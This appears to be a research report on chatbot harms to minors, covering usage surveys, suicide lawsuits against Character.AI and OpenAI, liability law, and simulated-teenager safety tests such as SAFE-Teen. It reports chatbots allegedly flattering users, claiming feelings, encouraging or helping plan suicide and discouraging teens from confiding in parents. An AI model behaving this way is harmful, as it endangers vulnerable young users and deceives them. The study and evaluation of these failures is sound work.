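# Chatbot harms to minors: the evidence, and the policy of conditioning, restricting or withdrawing release

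## What are these chatbots, and how many minors use them?

A chatbot is a program that answers in natural language. Most of today's chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text, and they became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Children and teenagers use them mainly for homework, information and amusement. A minority also talk to them about their feelings, and parents of several teenagers who died by suicide have sued the companies, alleging that a chatbot contributed to the death. American state legislatures have responded quickly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Each law has to define what it regulates, and the chatbot a teenager talks to has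 several layers.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Training adjusts a language model's billions of numerical settings until the model predicts well how a piece of text continues. When a user sends a message, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The program usually picks partly at random, so even the developer cannot know in advance what a given reply will be, and a chatbot that answers a worrying message well one day may answer the same message badly the next.

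Further training shapes the chatbot's tone. People rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones raters prefer. According to JCOTS, this kind of training leads to sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. A chatbot produces a sympathetic sentence the same way it produces a recipe or a historical date, by generating a likely continuation of the text. The sentence has no feeling behind it, but people readily respond to it as they would to a friend's sympathy.

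A chatbot product combines a language model with the company's instructions to it, filters that screen messages, an interface, age rules and often a memory. A language model retains nothing from earlier conversations by itself, so a product with memory stores notes about the user and adds them to the text the model reads in later conversations. Role-play often comes from a few paragraphs of hidden instructions that tell the model which character to play. A company can switch off memory or role-play for some users without changing the model. One model can also run many products. JCOTS lists stand-alone apps, tools inside browsers and search engines, features of social media platforms and characters in video games.

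A law can apply at any of these levels. It can require the developer to test a model before other companies build on it. It can require the operator of a product to establish users' ages, or to respond in a set way when someone mentions suicide. Or it can bar a single function, such as romantic role-play, for users under 18. A rule for the model applies to homework tutors as well as virtual girlfriends. A rule for one function leaves the rest of the product unaffected, but it must define that function tightly enough that a company cannot avoid the rule by renaming the feature.

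### General-purpose and companion chatbots

Companies offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for many tasks, though users may also turn to them for emotional support. They design or market companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of the 2026 state bills targeted companion chatbots specifically.

Teenagers also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. The *UK National Survey on Teen AI Companion User Attitudes* (2026), which researchers at Bangor University ran in November 2025, questioned 1,009 users of AI companions aged 13 to 18. Of these, 78% reported using ChatGPT as a companion. One of the researchers concluded in *Intimate Functionality* (Tech Policy Press) that a policy for a special category of companion product would miss most of the actual use. The team had screened 1,279 teenagers to find these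 users, and only 270 had never used an AI companion, so about 79% of those screened had used one under this broad definition.

JCOTS came to a similar view and judged the distinction "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the risks it reviewed arise from the underlying technology and from design features that both kinds of chatbot share. It also cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. JCOTS's conclusion goes a little too far, since JCOTS itself reports heightened risks from companion chatbots, and a legislature could reasonably set stricter requirements for them. But the usage data do show that a law covering only companion products leaves out the chatbot teenagers most often confide in.

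### How many minors use them, and for what

Most of the American figures come from three organisations. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling body, asked about chatbots in general in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation, asked about AI companions in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), and recommends that nobody under 18 use them. RAND, a policy research institute, and several partner institutions ran two surveys on mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) covers early 2025, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covers November 2025. Only Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes children under 12.

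| Survey | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faverio and Sidoti (Pew) | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, Sept–Oct 2025 | Do you ever use an AI chatbot, and how often? | 64% use one; 28% daily |
| Robb and Mann (Common Sense Media) | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | How often do you interact with AI companions? | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more; 13% daily |
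| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | 1,058 people aged 12–21, Feb–March 2025 | Have you sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous? | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | 1,009 people aged 12–21, Nov 2025 | Have you ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, when sad, angry, nervous or stressed? | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Have you ever used AI chatbots? | 67%; 58% of those aged 9–12 |

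Pew found that 59% of all teenagers use ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Gemini, 20% for Meta AI and 9% for Character.AI. Overall chatbot use rises with age, from 57% of those aged 13 and 14 to 68% of those aged 15 to 17. Unlike the other chatbots, Character.AI is more popular in lower-income households, with 14% of teenagers using it in households with incomes under $75,000 and 7% in richer ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of parents said that their teenager used chatbots at all.

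The 72% figure for AI companions and the 9% figure for Character.AI, the best-known companion chatbot, come from different questions. Before asking anything, Robb and Mann showed respondents a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" to talk with, which included ChatGPT or Claude when used that way. Pew Research Center's (2025) questionnaire had a narrower item, which asked chatbot users which of six named products they ever use. A 15-year-old who talks over a bad day with ChatGPT but has never opened Character.AI would count towards the 72% but not the 9%.

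Common Sense Media's 72% for companions exceeds Pew's 64% for chatbots of every kind, even though companions are a type of chatbot. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models behind them, and that the number could be a bit inflated. That would explain a high figure for companions, but not one higher than the figure for all chatbots. The wording probably explains some of the gap, because a teenager who tried a chatbot once could truthfully tell Pew that they do not use one. Sampling may explain more of it. Pew drew its respondents from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling of addresses. According to the methodology note in eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 341 of Common Sense Media's 1,060 respondents came from a panel without random recruitment.

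Robb and Mann found that 12% of teenagers use AI companions for emotional or mental health support, 9% as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Pew also found that 12% use chatbots for emotional support. For 2025, "about one American teenager in eight" is therefore a much safer description of emotional use than "nearly three in four". A more loosely worded question produced a higher figure in March 2026, when 37% of the children who use AI, or roughly a third of all children aged 9 to 17, told Common Sense Media that they had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. Only 5% of all the children surveyed said they would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person.

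The RAND surveys suggest growth over about nine months, going by the fieldwork dates, although the second paper describes the interval as a year. Some of the growth may reflect a change in the question, which added "stressed" to the list of feelings in the later survey. Both samples also include people up to age 21, and adults made up 37% of the weighted sample in early 2025 and 40% in November. If adults are excluded using the shares given in the two papers, about 8% of minors had sought such advice in the earlier survey and about 16% in the later one. These figures are rough, since the earlier survey reached only 147 people aged 18 to 21, but they suggest that the increase was steeper among minors than the headline numbers imply.

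Most of the new users seem to seek advice only occasionally. Among those who sought advice, the share doing so at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so monthly users made up 8 or 9% of all respondents in both surveys.

Of those who asked for advice, 92.7% in early 2025 and 91.7% in November found it at least somewhat helpful, and 25.0% in November called it very helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that such ratings may reflect flattery by the chatbot more than the quality of its advice, and neither survey measured whether anyone's health improved. In the November survey, 63.3% of those who had sought advice had told no one about it, and 28.0% had told a friend. Since 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, in most cases no adult was in a position to notice bad advice.

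### Why adolescents may react differently from adults

The case for treating minors separately starts from development. Robb and Mann describe adolescence as a critical period for identity, social skills and independence in relationships, when critical thinking and emotional regulation are still maturing. A chatbot that is always available and mostly agrees might therefore shape a 14-year-old's expectations of other people more than a 40-year-old's. Some survey results fit this. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were more likely than those aged 15 to 17 to trust a companion's advice (27% against 20%). Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) reports that 56% of users in the UK survey believed AI companions can think or understand, although 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. But these results don't compare minors with adults, or show that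 trusting a chatbot leads to harm. JCOTS thought that minors may be more susceptible, but found limited scientific evidence on their use and noted documented harms among adults as well. Greater susceptibility among minors is plausible, given what psychologists know about adolescence in general. Testing this for chatbots, and measuring any difference, would take a study of teenagers and adults using the same product.

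### Conditional release, restriction and withdrawal

Conditional release is legal permission to offer a model or product only while it meets stated safety conditions. For example, a state might let a company offer a chatbot to teenagers if the chatbot passes a test of how it responds to talk of suicide, and suspend the permission if a later version fails.

A restriction limits who may use a model or product, or which of its functions they may use. The British government plans to allow only adults to use chatbots that simulate sexual relationships or role-play. Researchers writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute call this a reasonable step, but one that addresses a small part of the risks that young people themselves find most pressing. Any age restriction depends on age assurance, a way of establishing how old a user is. The number of people a restriction affects depends on how it defines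 the product. In the autumn of 2025, a rule covering only Character.AI would have affected 9% of American teenagers. A rule covering all chatbots would have affected 64%, most of whom used them to look things up or do schoolwork.

Withdrawal means ending the supply of a model or product that was already available. Unlike a withdrawal, a ban on a whole category needs no finding about any particular product. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes giving authorities the power to recall companion chatbots as they recall drugs and medical devices, targeting specific harms and placing responsibility on the manufacturer. The effect of a withdrawal depends on what the authority withdraws. A company can take a companion app off the market and still supply the model behind it to other apps. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to copy and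 run, can stop distributing it but cannot retrieve existing copies.

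## What do the deaths linked to chatbots, and the lawsuits over them, show?

An authority that wants to withdraw a chatbot needs evidence that it harmed someone. For minors, much of the public evidence comes from lawsuits, because bereaved parents have found their children's conversations and quoted them in court. But a complaint gives only the family's side. When a company asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Only a trial tests the facts, and by October 2026 no jury had decided whether a chatbot caused a minor's death.

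### The teenagers' cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The fullest public account of her allegations is in Judge Anne Conway's ruling on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). Garcia alleges that her son talked mainly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, that the conversations became romantic and sexual, and that within a couple of months he was addicted, spending more time alone in his room and quitting the basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about Character.AI, blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone on 23 February.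 Five days later he found it and wrote to his favourite character that he could come home to her right away. The character asked him to do so, and moments later he took his own life.

The last messages quoted in the order never mention death, so a filter that searches for words about suicide would probably have let them through. A person who had read the earlier conversations might have understood them. Garcia also cites the characters' earlier remarks about suicide.

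Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported. The companies disclosed no terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

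One of the Colorado cases concerned Juliana Peralta, who was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents sued Character.AI in September 2025. They alleged that she had confided suicidal thoughts to a character, and that the product did not direct her to help or alert an adult. The case settled before any court had tested these allegations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over thousands of chats, that it began discussing methods of suicide with him in January, and that by April it was helping him plan his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claims that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more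 than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also quoted him as telling ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cited messages in which he described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. The company accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer, and objected to OpenAI's argument that Adam had broken its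 terms of use.

The two sides' numbers are compatible. A reply that recommends a crisis line may mention suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the 100 or more referrals. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote in the rest of the conversations. The number of flagged messages probably matters more for judging the company's conduct. If OpenAI's own system detected more than 200 mentions of suicide and the conversations continued, the company had information that it could have acted on. Only the sealed transcripts could show how the referrals fit with the alleged help in planning.

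In the most recent of these cases, the family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the family, says he was healthy, at the top of his class and had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering and death was freedom. It also reports that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This account comes entirely from the family's side. The lawyers expect the case to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that already includes many of the suits against OpenAI.

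The claim that Habib had no earlier problems matters because OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies heavily on Adam's history. If the claim is true, OpenAI cannot point to years of documented risk in Habib's case. But a teenager with no recorded history may still have been in distress that nobody noticed, especially since most of those who sought a chatbot's advice in RAND's later survey had told no one.

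The allegations also differ in what the chatbot did wrong. Setzer's and Peralta's parents say their children became attached to fictional characters, which a ban on companion chatbots for minors might have prevented. Raine and Habib used ChatGPT, which such a ban might not cover. A rule requiring a fixed response to talk of suicide is most relevant to Raine's conversations. It might have done little for Habib if his conversations were as abstract as his family's lawyers say.

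### The states' lawsuits

State governments have also sued, mostly alleging that companies misled the public. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. The Florida Attorney General is suing under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The law professor Andhov, in *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), called the suit one of the most significant actions a state had brought against an AI company. Less than two weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, according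 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims of safety, especially to parents. For example, the states object that OpenAI rated its app as suitable from age 12 or 13. They allege that ChatGPT has assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

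Arizona also says that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

The states coordinated their eight suits, share the same lawyers and use large identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. The complaints also cover issues well beyond teenagers, namely tax advice and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued Character.AI instead.

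Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win penalties by showing that a company made misleading statements about safety. Unlike a family suing over a death, it does not have to prove that the product caused one. The state suits could therefore succeed without settling what happened to Adam Raine. They may still produce new evidence, since the states can demand internal documents about what OpenAI knew.

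### Whether a chatbot is a product

Families usually sue under product liability law, which can hold the maker of a defective product liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. A company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was negligent. Calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law (George Mason University, 2026), which some critics consider highly punitive.

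Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Florida's strict liability law gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition that settles whether software is one. Judge Conway, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, started from the rule that courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products. Courts had rejected product claims against the makers of violent video games when the harm allegedly came from the ideas in the games. But courts have sometimes treated the thing that delivers the words as a product. A Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

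Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, holding that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the app's design was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway accepted that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, interprets the ruling as extending to chatbots reasoning that courts had already applied to social media.

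A missing age check is fairly clearly a matter of design rather than expression. The chatbot's replies are much harder to classify, because the company's training decisions shape what the model writes. If training made a model agree with a suicidal teenager, the family's lawyer will call the agreement a design defect, and the company's lawyer will call it expression. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks sycophancy currently makes this kind of encouragement inherent in generative AI. This could help either side. A company can argue that nobody knew how to build a safer model, but it can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable if the tendency is so well known.

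### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants' broadest argument was that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. According to Futurism, they argued that it protects even harmful speech that allegedly results in suicide. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI system.

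Free-speech advocates criticised this part of the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force. A novel is protected even if a reader harms himself after reading it, and a company chooses how its model will talk, much as a publisher chooses what to print. But nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved the messages that Setzer received. Conway left room to revisit the point later in the case, but the parties settled before she could.

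Section 230, a federal provision from 1996, is a separate defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). If a stranger's post on a social network harms a teenager, the network is usually immune because the stranger wrote it.

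A chatbot company has a harder case to make, because its own model generates the reply. The company could argue that users supply the prompts and other people wrote the training text. Character.AI might add that users create many of its characters. But those users enter only a name, a description and some further details, and Garcia alleges that even these custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The immunity seems unlikely to cover sentences that the company's system composed, although a court might rule differently where a chatbot merely repeats someone else's text.

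The defendants in Garcia relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product, so the ruling does not support Stan's broad claim that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Families can try to avoid Section 230 immunity by suing over design rather than content. That approach worked against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, when a California jury held both companies liable for a young woman's addiction to social media.

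### Proving the cause of a suicide

A company is not liable for a suicide unless it had a legal duty towards the person who died. The usual example in Florida is a hospital with a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son, but Conway found a duty because Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, partly because Google's own researchers had warned that people read too much meaning into a model's text. That allegation was enough for the claim to proceed.

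The family must then prove that the company caused the death. The death must have been a foreseeable result of what the company did, and it must be more likely than not that the person would have lived if the company had acted properly. In Setzer's case, the timing fits more than one explanation. He declined after he downloaded the app, which fits Garcia's account. But an unhappy teenager may also turn to a chatbot because he is already declining, and Setzer had lost access to his phone in his last week. The therapist's mistake shows how hard it is to identify the cause, since a professional who talked to Setzer, but not about Character.AI, settled on a different one.

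Earlier risk factors do not automatically clear a company either. A vulnerable person can still die because of someone else's wrongful act, and a chatbot that helps a suicidal boy plan may move him from thinking about suicide to attempting it. OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine's past weakens the claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but does much less to weaken the claim that it helped him plan his suicide. ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals are better evidence against the second claim, if they came when he needed them and its other replies did not undermine them.

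A claim for failure to warn requires narrower proof. Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. A jury can judge whether she would have done so more easily than it can reconstruct a boy's state of mind. But even a parent who acts may not manage to prevent access, as the confiscated phone shows.

In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the chatbot's user, an adult, planned and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another suit over an adult user, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the theories in that case as untested.

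### What the courts have decided so far

Garcia's case received much attention but resolved few questions. Conway let the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices go forward, and rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also kept Google in the case, finding that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and knew the underlying model was defective. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties settled the following January. No higher court has reviewed her reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

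The settlements are even less informative. Companies settle weak claims to avoid cost and publicity and strong ones to avoid a verdict, and because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell which kind these were. The ruling still mattered in practice because it showed that a case about a minor's death could survive a motion to dismiss. A company that had expected to end such cases early now has to consider the possibility of handing over internal documents and facing a jury.

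### The chat logs of 19 users

Lawyers choose which messages to quote, so a few excerpts from a complaint may misrepresent a conversation that ran for months. A study of complete logs avoids that problem. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The volunteers came through a survey and a support organisation for such users, and some had already told their stories to journalists. Only four gave their ages, which ranged from 30 to 55, so the study offers no evidence specific to minors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the lawsuits, accounted for 81% of the chats.

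The researchers first read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each a definition with examples of messages that do or do not fit. One code marks messages in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and another marks those in which a chatbot claims to be conscious. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, it processed a message together with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. The researchers generally counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but required at least 9 for messages about harm.

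They then checked 560 of the machine's decisions by hand, and 77.9% matched the majority of human readers. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.57 for the machine and 0.61 among the human readers. So the coding is moderately reliable, and some of the error comes from questions on which people also disagree.

Two of the researchers read every user message that the machine had flagged as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 of the 81 suicidal ones and 82 of the 133 violent ones. They then checked whether certain kinds of reply appeared within the next three messages. One reply can both acknowledge a feeling and discourage an act, so the percentages overlap.

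| Chatbot's response | After a suicidal message | After a violent message |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The figure for encouraging violence is doubtful, because Moore and colleagues give 33.3% in their chart and 17% in the text. The 9.9% for suicide is about seven of 69 messages, and since all 69 come from at most 19 people, one or two users could account for most of the seven. The double check by hand covered only the users' messages, and the machine alone coded the chatbot's replies. With a threshold as high as 9, it may have missed some replies that discouraged harm as well as some that encouraged it.

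Even so, the study makes it harder to dismiss the excerpts in the complaints as invented or extremely rare. In real conversations, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in only a little over half of the cases, and occasionally encouraged self-harm. This mixture also fits what both sides say about Adam Raine. A chatbot that often refers a user to help can still encourage self-harm at other times, so counting referrals doesn't establish that a product is safe.

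The logs contain other patterns that match the families' descriptions. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or similar behaviour, and all but one of the 19 users had a chatbot that claimed to have feelings or be conscious. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Moore and colleagues do not claim that the romance lengthened the conversations, since people already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely to declare love to it.

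### From chat records to the size of the problem

A complete chat log is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and when the user gave a warning. Combined with the company's internal records, it can also show whether a monitoring system detected the warning and what the company did next. These facts are often enough to identify a fault the company should fix. For example, no population study is needed to show that a product responded wrongly if it detected that a child was describing a suicide plan and kept helping.

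The same records do not show how common such failures are. Moore and colleagues accepted only people who reported harm, and then excluded logs without signs of delusion, so finding delusions in all 19 logs does not indicate what share of users develop them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is larger but has the same limit. It covers 185 reports, 102 of them involving delusions, and combines people's accounts of themselves with accounts of somebody else. More reports make it less likely that the harm is confined to a few isolated cases, but calculating a rate also requires the number of similar users who came to no harm.

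A chat log also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Chatbot use is so common among teenagers that some of those who die by suicide will have a chat history even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. Some teenagers may also have put off an attempt after a chatbot urged them to get help, but lawsuits over deaths do not include these cases. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of serious incidents with independent researchers, including borderline cases where no harm followed. Researchers could then compare users who were in similar distress but received different replies, which they cannot do with the court cases.

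## How do chatbots respond when tested as if by a teenager in trouble?

Researchers can make that kind of comparison without the companies' records by using a simulated-user test. A researcher, or a second language model, writes to the chatbot as a teenager in trouble, and graders judge the replies. Because the researchers control the teenager's side of the conversation, they can present the same problem to many chatbots, or change one detail and see whether the replies change.

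### How researchers build a test

Researchers start with a scenario, which describes what has happened to the teenager and what they want from the chatbot. They then add a persona, which specifies the teenager's age, writing style and willingness to talk. Age alone can affect the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) reports on 1,200 conversations with simulated children, in which models' safety scores were up to 11.5% lower with young children than with adolescents.

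Researchers also have to choose the number of turns. A single-turn test, with one message and one reply, is easy to run and repeat, but that message has to include every sign of danger. A longer test can reveal the problem gradually. If the researchers write all the teenager's messages in advance, every chatbot gets the same test, but the teenager never reacts to a reply. If a language model writes each message in response to the last reply, the conversation is more realistic, but the test varies from one chatbot to another. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research on how chatbots handle suicidal users. Most of the studies used single-turn prompts, and few of the prompts imitated young people.

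The criteria for grading a conversation can be yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about immediate danger, or scales for qualities like empathy. Clinicians can grade a few dozen conversations, but researchers rely on a language model to grade thousands, as Moore and colleagues did with the chat logs.

### General-purpose and companion chatbots in 2025

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 10 general-purpose and 15 companion. They adapted three cases used to teach medical students, one each about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. One researcher played the teenager in all 75 conversations and gave every chatbot the same prompts. Two paediatricians graded the conversations without knowing which chatbot had written which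 replies, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

| What the chatbot did | General-purpose (30 conversations) | Companion (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Replied appropriately | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Replied with empathy | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The gap is much too wide to be chance, and it is surprising that products marketed for friendship did so badly on empathy. But the two groups also differ in popularity and in whether they have self-harm policies. The median general-purpose chatbot had about 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the median companion. All 10 general-purpose chatbots had a published policy on self-harm, but only 7 of the 15 companions did. A small general-purpose chatbot might do as badly as the companions.

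The test can't rank individual products, because it included only three conversations with each chatbot and the replies are partly random. Brewster told Science News that his team had not compared the chatbots with clinicians, which makes the overall quality of the advice hard to judge. The team analysed its data between March and July 2025, and companies have since replaced the models, so the percentages describe versions that teenagers no longer use. The finding that companion chatbots responded poorly has some support from other work, cited by Zuromski and colleagues, in which companions rarely offered crisis resources unless the user prompted them.

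### What happens in longer conversations

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) looked at longer conversations. Its testers worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions in autumn 2025. They used teenagers' accounts for every chatbot except Claude, which only adults may use.

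When a tester clearly stated a wish to die in a single message, all four chatbots generally gave a crisis number and encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. Common Sense Media called this a significant improvement on earlier versions. The chatbots did much worse in longer conversations, where they were easy to distract and missed warning signs spread over several messages. In one conversation, the tester showed signs of a manic episode that the psychiatrists had scripted. She told Gemini that she had not slept for two days, and it urged her to rest. When she insisted that she felt fine and then said she was on top of the world, Gemini praised her energy and drew up a study plan for her exam. Claude was better at connecting scattered signs and harder to distract, though it too at first treated signs of an eating disorder as a stomach complaint.

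The assessment gives examples but no failure rates, so it can't show how much worse the long conversations were. It also changes both the length of the conversation and how explicit the mention of self-harm is. Education Week described a pair of tests in which ChatGPT responded well to an explicit mention and missed an indirect one in a longer conversation, so either difference could explain the failure. To separate the two, a researcher has to hold the conversation constant and vary only what the teenager does next.

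### SAFE-Teen

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tested 18 chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers in trouble. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, some drawn from their own cases. A second clinician reviewed each scenario. The researchers turned the scenarios into 983 variants and ran them on the chatbots with and without extra instructions about young users, producing 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. The chatbots were general-purpose models, with one model counted twice under different settings. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenagers.

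The variants start as a single conversation, which runs until the chatbot asks about something the teenager has not mentioned, suggests outside help or refuses a request. The program then copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing to talk to a parent or declining to. Because the copies are identical up to that reply, any consistent difference afterwards must come from it.

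A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded every conversation on 22 criteria, one at a time. It first checked whether the criterion applied, then marked the chatbot's handling as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Fourteen criteria concern acute harm, including suicide, abuse and eating disorders. Six concern medical and therapeutic boundaries, such as not diagnosing the user. The other two are that the chatbot should not become a romantic partner and should not encourage emotional dependence.

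| Area | Failure rate without extra instructions | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Acute harm | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries | 47.4% | 32.0% |
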